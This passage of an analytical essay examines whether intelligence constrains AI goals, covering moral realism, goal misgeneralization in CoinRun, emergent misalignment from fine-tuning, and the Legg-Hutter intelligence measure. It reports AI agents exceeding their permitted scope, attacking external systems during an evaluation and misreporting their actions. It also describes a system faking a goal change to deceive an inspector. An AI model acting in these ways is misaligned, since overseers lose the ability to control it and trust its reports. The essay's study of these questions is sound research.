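Reflection would be more likely to change a machine's goal if some goals really were better than others. Moral realism is the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If it is true, a machine might discover that murder is wrong much as it discovers that copper conducts electricity.

According to Müller and Cannon, Kant held that greater rationality brings both better insight into what is moral and better motivation to act on it. This has some intuitive force, because if someone says he knows that torture is wrong but sees no reason at all to refrain from it, we may suspect that he doesn't understand what "wrong" means. *On the Impossibility of Intelligent Paperclip Maximizers* defends a similar view in its author's comments. It argues that suffering is bad for any creature that suffers, so its badness is not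 just a matter of human taste, and that highly intelligent machines should therefore settle on a limited set of rational goals.

Häggström argues that this hope depends on three things, which he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order when they hold together in the right way:

- there is an objectively true morality;
- any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is;
- any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what it is must act on it.

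He calls these realism, cognitivism and internalism. (Philosophers more often use "cognitivism" for the view that moral statements express beliefs, which can be true or false.)

All three conditions are necessary. Moral facts that a machine could not discover would make no difference to what it did. Suppose the true morality consisted of the Ten Commandments and the Go-playing machine could work out that killing everyone would break them. Without the third condition, Häggström expects, as Hume would have, that the machine would think something like "Yes, but so what", since it cares about winning at Go.

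A defender can reply that this machine has learned only which actions the Commandments forbid, not that those actions are wrong, and that anyone who really understood that they are wrong would feel some pull to avoid them. But then the machine could lack this insight and still know everything else, including how any human would answer any question about ethics. The defender has to explain why lacking the insight would make the machine worse at planning or prediction. If it wouldn't, a machine could be highly capable without it.

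Häggström is sceptical about the Tall Order but thinks nobody should be certain that it is false. It requires three conditions, which lowers the odds. If the first had an even chance, and each of the others had an even chance given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all three holding would be one in eight.

Even a machine that acted on the true morality could be dangerous to us and misaligned with the people it was supposed to serve. Häggström takes an example from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which the true morality turns out to be hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that what matters is total pleasure minus suffering. The machine would then have strong moral reasons to rearrange as much matter as possible into whatever form feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the best form, so it would kill us all. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the machine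 leaves us the Milky Way and uses the other hundred billion or so galaxies to maximize pleasure. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate that position.

If the Tall Order were true, an examiner could infer an agent's goals from its intelligence, but would first have to establish that the agent was intelligent enough. Less intelligent agents could still want almost anything.

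### Goals and beliefs that change together

Intelligence could also affect agents' goals without making them all converge. Häggström credits Armstrong with the idea of picturing an agent's goal as moving through the space of possible goals and asking where it can settle. The orthogonality thesis suggests that it can settle almost anywhere, while the Tall Order suggests that it can settle in only one place. If the truth lies in between, designers would have less freedom than the orthogonality thesis suggests and would need to start an AI with a goal near a settling point that is good for us.

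The AI researcher Jessica Taylor defends a view of this kind in *The Obliqueness Thesis*. She first rejects the claim that final goals tend to converge to a point as intelligence increases, which she calls the diagonality thesis and bases on remarks by the philosopher Nick Land. She argues that the standard theories of ideal reasoning leave too much open. Bayesian probability theory specifies how an agent should change its beliefs when it gets new evidence, but it leaves some choice of starting beliefs, and an agent's belief in a claim that no evidence can test depends entirely on those starting beliefs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory similarly leaves the choice of utility function open.

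But Taylor also rejects the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a strange goal need not make an agent more complicated or less efficient. She doubts that agents divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and goals that stay the same. She thinks some parts of a mind are oblique, meaning they change as the agent gets smarter, but not towards one fixed destination.

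In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) mention an AI that wants as many souls as possible to go to heaven and then works out that heaven doesn't exist. It could abandon the goal or pursue the closest alternative, but the original goal may not determine which it should do. A less intelligent AI might never have faced this choice. Even if the goal concerns real objects such as paperclips, a machine that learned about them from photographs might have to decide, once it understood chemistry, whether a clip too small to see should count.

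Taylor's objection doesn't count against the weak form of the thesis. A machine that has settled on what counts as a paperclip could still be very intelligent and have the goal of making as many as possible. In practice, though, her view gives an examiner a reason to recheck a system's goal when the system becomes more capable.

### Agents with a reason to change their goals

Miller and colleagues also distinguish a strong orthogonality thesis from a weak one, but define them differently from Taylor and Yudkowsky. In their strong version, nearly any goal is compatible with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment. In their weak version, for each combination of goal and intelligence level, there is some environment in which the two are compatible. They argue only against the strong version.

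An agent can sometimes serve its goal by giving it up, because other agents may see what it wants and react to that. Without such reactions, a paperclip maximizer could adopt whatever behaviour produced the most paperclips and go on wanting paperclips. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that reads a paperclip maximizer's source code and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer refuses, the stronger AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the maximizer obeys, the stronger AI will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the maximizer rewrites its goal.

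Something similar could happen in the workshop, where the clip-maker can produce at most 4 clips. Suppose a visitor who can read its goal offers it 5 clips if it starts to want staples instead. It accepts because 5 clips is better than 4 by its old goal. Afterwards it charges twice and makes staples, planning exactly as well as before.

Miller and colleagues expect such changes mainly when the agent believes the change would better serve its present goal, cares how others treat it, and has a goal that others can at least partly observe. For example, if two agents must agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing, an agent that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80, but if both have this preference, they get nothing.

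It is harder to say whether an agent should make itself unable to lie. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If an attacker knows that the castle is weak, he will destroy it and the AI will lose an amount D. If he knows that it is strong, he will leave it alone. If he can't tell, he will raid the surrounding fields and the AI will lose a smaller amount, r. When everyone knows that the AI can lie, attackers can't rely on what it says, so it always loses r. When everyone knows that it can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, so attackers can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. It then loses D half the time, or D/2 on average. The AI should therefore keep the ability to lie if r is less than D/2. It has to understand the game to choose well, which is why Miller and colleagues expect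 an AI's final goal to depend partly on its intelligence.

A series of such changes can leave an agent opposed to its original goal, even if each change looked like an improvement when it was made. Suppose a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and each gives equal weight to both products so that they can trust each other. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree, because under their shared goal enough extra thumbtacks would make up for having no paperclips. The original paperclip maximizer now hates paperclips.

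Miller and colleagues go furthest when they imagine many AIs with the same technology competing for scarce resources, with no agreement to limit competition. If being slightly less competitive is fatal, each AI has to keep giving more weight to whatever makes it a good ally or a dangerous enemy, and less to its original goal. They suggest the survivors might end up with nearly the same utility function, but stress that this might not happen.

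The examples from Miller and colleagues make it risky to assume that capable agents will keep their original goals. But every paperclip maximizer in these examples changes its goal because it is good at getting paperclips, so the examples already assume that a capable agent can have a strange goal. Miller and colleagues also say that an AI far more powerful than everyone else would have little reason to change its goal. A system does have a reason to change its goal when an examiner can inspect that goal and will switch the system off if he dislikes it. But the system would serve its old goal even better if it could convince the examiner that it had changed without actually changing.

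### Values that decide what to think about

The planner compares every plan before it uses its goal. This is easy with 64 plans, but Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that nothing could work this way in the real world. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which makes roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, more than there are particles in the universe. A chatbot that writes 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers. An intelligent agent must therefore ignore nearly all of its options without examining them. Knowing what to ignore is difficult, and AI researchers call this difficulty the frame problem.

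Heylighen thinks that values solve this problem. An animal spits out a bitter berry without working out whether it is poisonous, because evolution has made the taste unpleasant. The unpleasantness is both a judgment that the berry is bad and a prediction that it may cause illness, so here knowledge and values can't be separated. He argues that language models learn knowledge and values together from human writing. He says there is zero probability that a model asked to design a system that maximizes paperclip production will suggest human bodies as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

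This is a good objection to anyone who expects a real machine to resemble the planner. But an agent can have some way to decide what is relevant, as it must, without having values like ours. Chess programs beat every human without looking at 10⁸⁸ sequences, and they pick out promising moves by how likely those moves are to lead to a win. Heylighen would answer that chess is a closed world, and that a system pursuing only one goal would be too inflexible for an open one. He may be right that such a system would be less creative than one with many values. Still, an agent that wanted only paperclips could learn a great deal about people, because people can supply wire or cut off its electricity.

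His figure of zero is also hard to reconcile with the rest of his paper. He describes an AI that learns that its user is about to lose his job and digs up incriminating material to blackmail the boss. He says that developers need guardrails, or training to refuse such actions, and that there is no guarantee against people getting around them. If learning from human writing were enough to rule out harmful steps, the guardrails would be unnecessary.

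Heylighen's argument is mostly about what current language models are likely to do. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes the claim that unfriendly AI is possible, which is easy to defend, from the claim that it is fairly likely, which is harder to defend. It calls the first the motte and the second the bailey, after the mound and courtyard of a medieval castle. Heylighen disputes the second claim, and if he is right about how language models learn, we have less reason to expect them to become paperclip maximizers.

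He doesn't refute the motte, and at the end of his paper he comes close to defending it. He warns that if AI agents could copy themselves with variations, those that spread best would multiply, and they might evolve their own values and compete with us for electricity. He thinks their intelligence could make them much more dangerous than a computer virus, so he must accept that an intelligent agent can have goals that conflict with ours.

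## Evidence from trained systems that are capable and misaligned

Even if capable agents with unwanted goals are possible, training might never produce one. Failure at a task doesn't prove that a system has the wrong goal, because it may lack the skill. Good evidence of a wrong goal would be a system that does badly at the intended task but keeps the skills it had before and uses them to bring about some other result.

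### An agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) provided the first experimental examples. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a reward. The researchers used it to train a neural network on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else gives any. Each level has a different computer-generated layout, so memorizing a series of moves doesn't help. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

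The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent in an unfamiliar situation keeps its capabilities but pursues the wrong goal. If the agent had died on the way or got stuck, that would have been a failure of capability.

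Counting coins is a poor way to detect this, because an agent that runs to the right will touch many coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the misplaced coin in 59.13% of levels, which makes it look like a mediocre coin collector. But a baseline agent got the coin in 55.50%, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues allowed for accidental contact by working out how often their agent would have hit an invisible coin. Their agent got the visible coin somewhat more often than that, so it may not have been completely indifferent to coins.

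It is harder to tell whether the agent's goal was instead to move right or to reach the wall. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent went through and kept going right in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall. But the network also had a part called the critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. So even in this small system, the part that chose actions behaved as if its goal was to move right, while the critic gave the highest estimates for being at the wall.

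Other games gave similar results. An agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze kept going to that corner after the researchers moved the cheese. Another learned to find a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. A third earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was useful. When keys outnumbered chests two to one, it still made detours to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

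These failures were fairly easy to prevent. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent whose training coins were spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. The designers of CoinRun knew what to vary, but someone training an agent for a more complicated job may not realize that two things have always occurred together. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* doubts that such cases show a dangerous degree of misgeneralization and points out that many of them involve very simple systems.

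### Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

Anyone can see that the CoinRun agent is going somewhere on purpose, but Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test. It compares two explanations of an observed path, written τ. One is that the path came from an agent pursuing some reward function R, and the other is that it came from a "device", d, which follows a rule without pursuing anything. Each explanation gives the path a probability:

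p_agent(τ) = Σ P(τ | R) · P(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ P(τ | d) · P(d)

The sums run over all the reward functions and devices under consideration, each weighted by how plausible it was beforehand. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment but, on average, p_agent is greater than p_device.

One test estimates the probability that an agent is pursuing a goal. It was tried on a grid of squares where an agent had to walk to a target. When the target moved and the agent walked efficiently to the target's old position, the test gave a probability of 0.9999. When an agent had memorized one route and got lost after starting from a different square, the probability was 0.067.

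The workshop gives an even simpler case. Suppose an agent is equally likely to want to maximize clips, staples or energy, and always picks the best plan. Each goal has exactly one best plan, so an agent would produce the clip-maker's plan with probability 1/3. A device that picks any of the 64 plans at random would produce it with probability 1/64. If we thought beforehand that agents and devices were equally likely, we should now be about 96% sure that the clip-maker is an agent. The blunderer's plan isn't the best for any of the three goals, so the test classes the blunderer as a device.

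The result depends on which goals we include. If we added the goal of making exactly one staple on the second move and nothing else, the blunderer's plan would be one of several best plans, and it could count as an agent. Langosco and colleagues say that choosing a useful set of goals and weights is generally hard, and that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments. For a language model, researchers have to use rougher methods, such as testing its abilities separately from its behaviour.

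### Narrow training that changes other behaviour

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, usually to change how it does one kind of task. Jan Betley and colleagues found that it can also change how the model behaves on other tasks. They fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated eradicating humans. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

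Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced it with other kinds of training in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. A version fine-tuned on incorrect advice about car maintenance suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Fine-tuning on correct advice did not cause misalignment.

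The researchers also rewarded another model, o3-mini, for inaccurate answers. It received only a numerical score for each of its own answers, with no examples of bad answers to imitate, but it became broadly misaligned too. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training may activate something the model had already learned. They found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that they associate with a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models made such answers rarer. After the insecure code training, further training on 200 harmless examples suppressed the misalignment completely. A model that had lost much of its general knowledge would be unlikely to recover it from so few examples, so the misalignment looks more like a change of character than a loss of knowledge.

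The share of misaligned answers varies greatly between studies. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), the rates were 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% for models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data. Each model gave 1,344 answers, all to questions on other subjects. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports misalignment even after fine-tuning on harmless but unusual data. Among coherent answers, the rate was 5.88% for a model trained on aesthetic preferences and 4.52% for one trained on scatological preferences. An earlier study had found 4.01% after training on explicitly misaligned code. Low rates therefore don't show that a model has learned anything malicious from its examples. Nearly a quarter of the 1,200 answers from the model with aesthetic preferences were too incoherent to count, so the training had also damaged its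 ability to answer coherently.

Domingues and colleagues tried to separate misalignment from such damage. They fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets and tested each model before and after for eight kinds of bad behaviour, using questions outside the subject of the training. Because some models behaved badly quite often to begin with, they measured the change as a share of the room left for it to get worse. If r is the rate of bad behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate after it, the shift is:

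Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

For example, a rise from 50% to 75% is a shift of 0.5. The models also took three capability tests, covering scientific knowledge, arithmetic word problems and following instructions, and their answers were checked for coherence. The table gives averages over the thirteen datasets, with changes in capability and coherence in percentage points.

| Model | Shift, all behaviours | Shift, anti-human sentiment | Change in capability | Change in coherence |
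|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.462 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.354 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.235 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.241 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.254 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.244 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.066 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.000 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Ministral's behavior changed most, but it also lost the most capability, so incompetence may explain part of its result. Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-12B are better evidence because they behaved considerably worse after fine-tuning while their capability scores rose slightly. The shift in anti-human sentiment is also more informative than the overall shift, which includes hallucination, because a model that has lost factual knowledge will make factual errors even if its goals haven't changed.

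However, coherence fell in every model, and the researchers excluded incoherent answers when they measured misalignment. For Qwen3-8B, this removed a large and possibly unrepresentative share of the answers. The newest model, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed, but this may not mean that it is safer, because its unusual design meant that the fine-tuning method adjusted less of it than of the other models.

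Larger models may be more susceptible to misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 between model size and severity of misalignment across 13 models trained on insecure code. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) Models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) drove the trend, while the smallest models barely changed. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the two results are compatible.

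Emergent misalignment shows that training can make a model behave much worse without making it much less capable. It is weaker evidence that the model has acquired a goal, because most of these tests judge separate answers to separate questions. A model can recommend robbing a bank without planning a robbery. Domingues and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models with identical scores on the usual eight questions often misbehaved in different ways. In 68% of such pairs, the shift in at least one kind of behaviour differed by more than 0.2. The CoinRun agent is much less capable than any of these models, but its goal is easier to identify.

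### Agents that exceeded their instructions in 2026

AI agents that carry out long tasks provide a better test, because they have to use their skills to make progress. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents left a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that they compromised external accounts and gained access to the company's systems while trying to complete their assignment. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, OpenAI said more than 1,000 agents were involved.

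METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation in August 2026. It concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. A lack of skill can't explain the break-in, but it is an awkward example of an AI pursuing a foreign goal, because the agents were apparently still concerned with the evaluation OpenAI had given them. They were misaligned in that they acted against their developer's intentions, but they may have been closer to an employee who breaks the law to meet a target than to a machine whose goal is to make paperclips.

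On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had fallen short on safety. Digital Trends writes that it had become more capable at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them, but was worse at staying within the limits users set. It could carry on without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. It was also less reliable in explaining what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that anything regarding safety and alignment involves a trade-off.

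The press reports don't give test results for GPT-6.1 Astra, but there are figures for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model that OpenAI did release. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it in simulated cybersecurity tasks, it completed an unauthorized attack on a software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, according to Eastern Eye. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did in a smaller set of tests. GPT-6 Astra sometimes continued even when its instructions said that anything not listed was out of bounds. In some runs it reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope and then took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

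This is close to the machine in Bensinger's reply to Loosemore, which understands what its makers want but doesn't act on it. It also counts against the idea that such failures are always misunderstandings. But the evidence is limited, because AISI ran the tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected that nothing was real. A more skilful model will also complete more attacks even if it attempts them no more often, so the rise from 6.3% to 29.2% reflects a change in ability as well as any change in willingness.

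Other companies' models misbehave too. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes test scenarios in which leading models sabotaged code and assisted fraud. Case studies like these show that capable models can act against their instructions, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Perhaps most failures come from no goal at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI systems go wrong by consistently pursuing something unintended or by being "a hot mess" whose actions don't further any goal. They give a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

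error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is how widely its results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose four machines have to cut wire into pieces 10 cm long. One always cuts the same length, and each of the others cuts two lengths equally often.

| Machine | Lengths (cm) | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
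|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always 13 | 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| B | 7 or 13 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| C | 11 or 15 | 13 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| D | 9 or 13 | 11 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 80% |

Machine A cuts as if its target were 13 cm, while Machine B has the right target but an unsteady blade. The researchers adapt this calculation to their tasks. In a multiple-choice test, for instance, a model that keeps picking the same wrong answer has high bias, while one that picks a different answer each time has high variance.

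They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming problems and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. The difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain this, because among attempts at the same question, the longer half were more incoherent than the shorter half, although about equally accurate.

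Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and their errors on easy questions were more consistent. But on the hardest questions, their errors were as incoherent as those of smaller models or more so, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

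Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal. If they are right, many low scores will come from unreliability rather than from low intelligence or a different goal. Averaging several attempts made systems more reliable in their tests, with variance falling in proportion to the number of attempts averaged and bias staying the same. But an agent acting in the real world often can't take back its first attempt.

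Error-incoherence is the share of a system's error that comes from variance, so it can rise when the system improves. Machine D is more accurate than machine C because it has the same variance and much less bias, but its error-incoherence is 80% instead of 31%. Higher error-incoherence in larger models may therefore mean only that they have learned what the task is.

The tasks also limit what the study can show about misalignment. Every task used for the split has a known right answer, and the researchers believe the training objectives behind them were not meaningfully wrong. If developers trained a model on a poorly chosen objective, the researchers would expect the resulting bias to dominate as the model becomes more capable. CoinRun shows that a bias can appear even when the reward is correct.

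A system can also pursue a goal consistently through varied actions. Suppose a model deliberately avoids the right answer to a question with four options and picks one of the three wrong ones at random. If we score its choices by squared error, a third of the error counts as variance, even though the model achieves its goal every time.

AISI's results for GPT-6 Astra raise a similar problem. Suppose we treat every run as an attempt at the same task and score it 1 if the model completed a forbidden attack and 0 if it didn't. The model completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, so the total error is 0.292, of which 0.085 is bias² and 0.207 is variance. About 71% of the error is therefore "incoherent". Yet each completed attack required a series of actions towards one result, so a model can be quite coherent within a run even when its behaviour is inconsistent between runs.

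### Capability and alignment scores across models

Researchers can also compare many models to see whether the more capable ones behave better. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that around half of AI safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability, including many tests of alignment and truthfulness. Bias and calibration had relatively low correlations with capability, and more capable models tended to do worse on sycophancy and weaponization risk. A high score on some safety tests may therefore mainly show that a model is capable.

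More recent studies mostly find a weak connection between capability and misalignment. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose harmful tools, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between capability and safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models but also among the most likely to choose harmful tools, while Claude 4 Sonnet was highly capable and much safer. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) studied the emails of models that ran simulated businesses. The profit a model could make on its own had almost no correlation (−0.07) with how often its emails were misaligned.

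Honesty may be an exception. A forum analysis, *smarter models lie less*, compared scores on an honesty test with three capability benchmarks and found correlations of 0.15, 0.47 and 0.52. Each correlation is based on fewer than thirty models, and the lowest could easily be due to chance.

Such results can change when researchers add models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and misalignment for the first 21 models, so the more capable ones tended to be less misaligned. The correlation was +0.07 for 19 models added later and −0.16 for all 40. The company that made a model mattered more than the model's capability. After an adjustment for capability, the company accounted for between a third and just over half of the variation in safety rankings, depending on the safety measure.

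The answer also depends on what "alignment" means. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) measures how well a model identifies the task its user wants done. Capability explained 43% of the differences between models on one set of tasks and 50% on another, while 39% of the differences were independent of capability on both sets. This partly supports Pinker's view that working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence. But a model can identify the right task and then not do it. GPT-6 Astra, for example, sometimes recognized the limits of its assignment and did not keep to them.

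Weak correlations fit the claim that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, but they can't show how models would behave if nobody trained them to behave well. Companies may also choose not to release models that behave badly, in which case a capable model with poor alignment scores, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, is missing from the comparison.

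## Why a test with a fixed objective scores misaligned systems as unintelligent

The capability scores in those comparisons came from fixed-objective tests, which can underrate a system that pursues a different objective. Adding more kinds of tests, on the assumption that a capable system should do well on some of them, may not solve this. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure scores an agent on every task that a computer could set, yet it can give a highly intelligent agent with the wrong goal the same score as an agent that does nothing.

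### A score over every computable task

Legg and Hutter describe a task as an exchange between an agent and an environment, written μ. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and the exchange repeats. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and earns a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. A clever player would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

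They define the universal intelligence of a policy π, written with the Greek letter upsilon, as:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance, as long as each reward is between 0 and 1 and the rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that an agent with policy π can expect to collect in environment μ. Because this total is capped at 1, an environment doesn't count for more just because it gives larger rewards or lasts longer.

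K(μ) is the description complexity of the environment μ in bits, so the weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit. An environment with a 20-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 30-bit program. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence, and Raven's matrices also test for that preference.

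The measure puts simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random gets a low score because it misses even the most obvious patterns. The chess computer Deep Blue also gets a low score, since it excels in one fairly complex environment and is useless in the others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards scores higher than both. A learner that remembers more of the past does better, and one that also plans ahead does better still.

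AIXI, the mathematical ideal that maximizes its reward signal, gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure because they derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had designed to match AIXI. At each step, AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI or work out an agent's exact score, since no program can calculate K in general, so *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) calls AIXI more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm. Researchers still use the measure as a point of reference. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) bases its rough notions of human-level AI and superintelligence on it, and treats AIXI as the theoretical limit of superintelligence.

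### Reward is the only thing that counts

The informal definition mentions "goals", but the formula has no symbol for what the agent wants. Legg and Hutter considered building a goal into each agent, but this would have limited the agent to that goal. Instead, they used reward to steer the agent, as food can steer a rat, and assumed that the agent tries to get as much reward as possible. "So in a sense its goal is fixed," they write. An agent that wants something else can pursue it, but what it achieves adds to V only if the environment happens to reward it.

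Averaging over environments does solve a different problem, which is that an intelligent choice can turn out badly through bad luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to the first and asks "Yes or no?" If you say yes, he gives you the note, and if you say no, he keeps it. He then asks about the next note. By the thirteenth round you have worked out that yes is the better answer, but he has secretly decided to shoot you if you give it. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. The measure accounts for this because it also includes simpler environments without the gun, where noticing the pattern is rewarded, and gives them more weight.

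Jessica Taylor pointed out in 2025 that this kind of averaging corrects for bad luck but not for different goals. Suppose a player has taken a vow of poverty and refuses every banknote. He may be cleverer than anyone else at the table, and he achieves his goal, but he leaves with nothing whether or not the questioner has a gun. Playing against a thousand other questioners wouldn't improve his score if they all paid in money. Taylor proposes scoring agents on their success at things that are useful for almost any goal.

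### Testing the workshop's agents

A staples test in the workshop gives one point for every staple. The staple-maker scores 4, the blunderer scores 1, and the clip-maker and the hoarder both score 0. An agent that picked one of the 64 plans at random would average 37/64, or about 0.58. The test therefore places the blunderer above chance and the clip-maker below it, although the clip-maker found the only one of the 64 plans that yields four clips.

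An examiner could try to be fairer by adding tests. Suppose there are four equally weighted tests, whose rewards are +1 per clip, −1 per clip, +1 per staple and −1 per staple. Every agent learns which test it is taking before its first move. The table adds two agents that use this information. The reward-follower picks a plan with the highest possible reward, and the reward-avoider picks one with the lowest.

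| Agent | +1 per clip | −1 per clip | +1 per staple | −1 per staple | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip-maker | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Staple-maker | 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Hoarder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blunderer | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Reward-follower | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Reward-avoider | 0 | −4 | 0 | −4 | −2 |

The clip-maker no longer scores worse than the blunderer, but the tests don't distinguish between them. Unless an agent changes its plan to suit each test's objective, it loses whatever it gains in one test in the test with the opposite sign.

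With only the two positive tests, the clip-maker would average 2 and the blunderer 0.5, which is the order we want. But the clip-maker would get its score because the examiner happened to think of clips. The hoarder may be just as capable, but it would average 0 because neither test gives points for energy.

### Why ignoring reward gives a score of exactly zero

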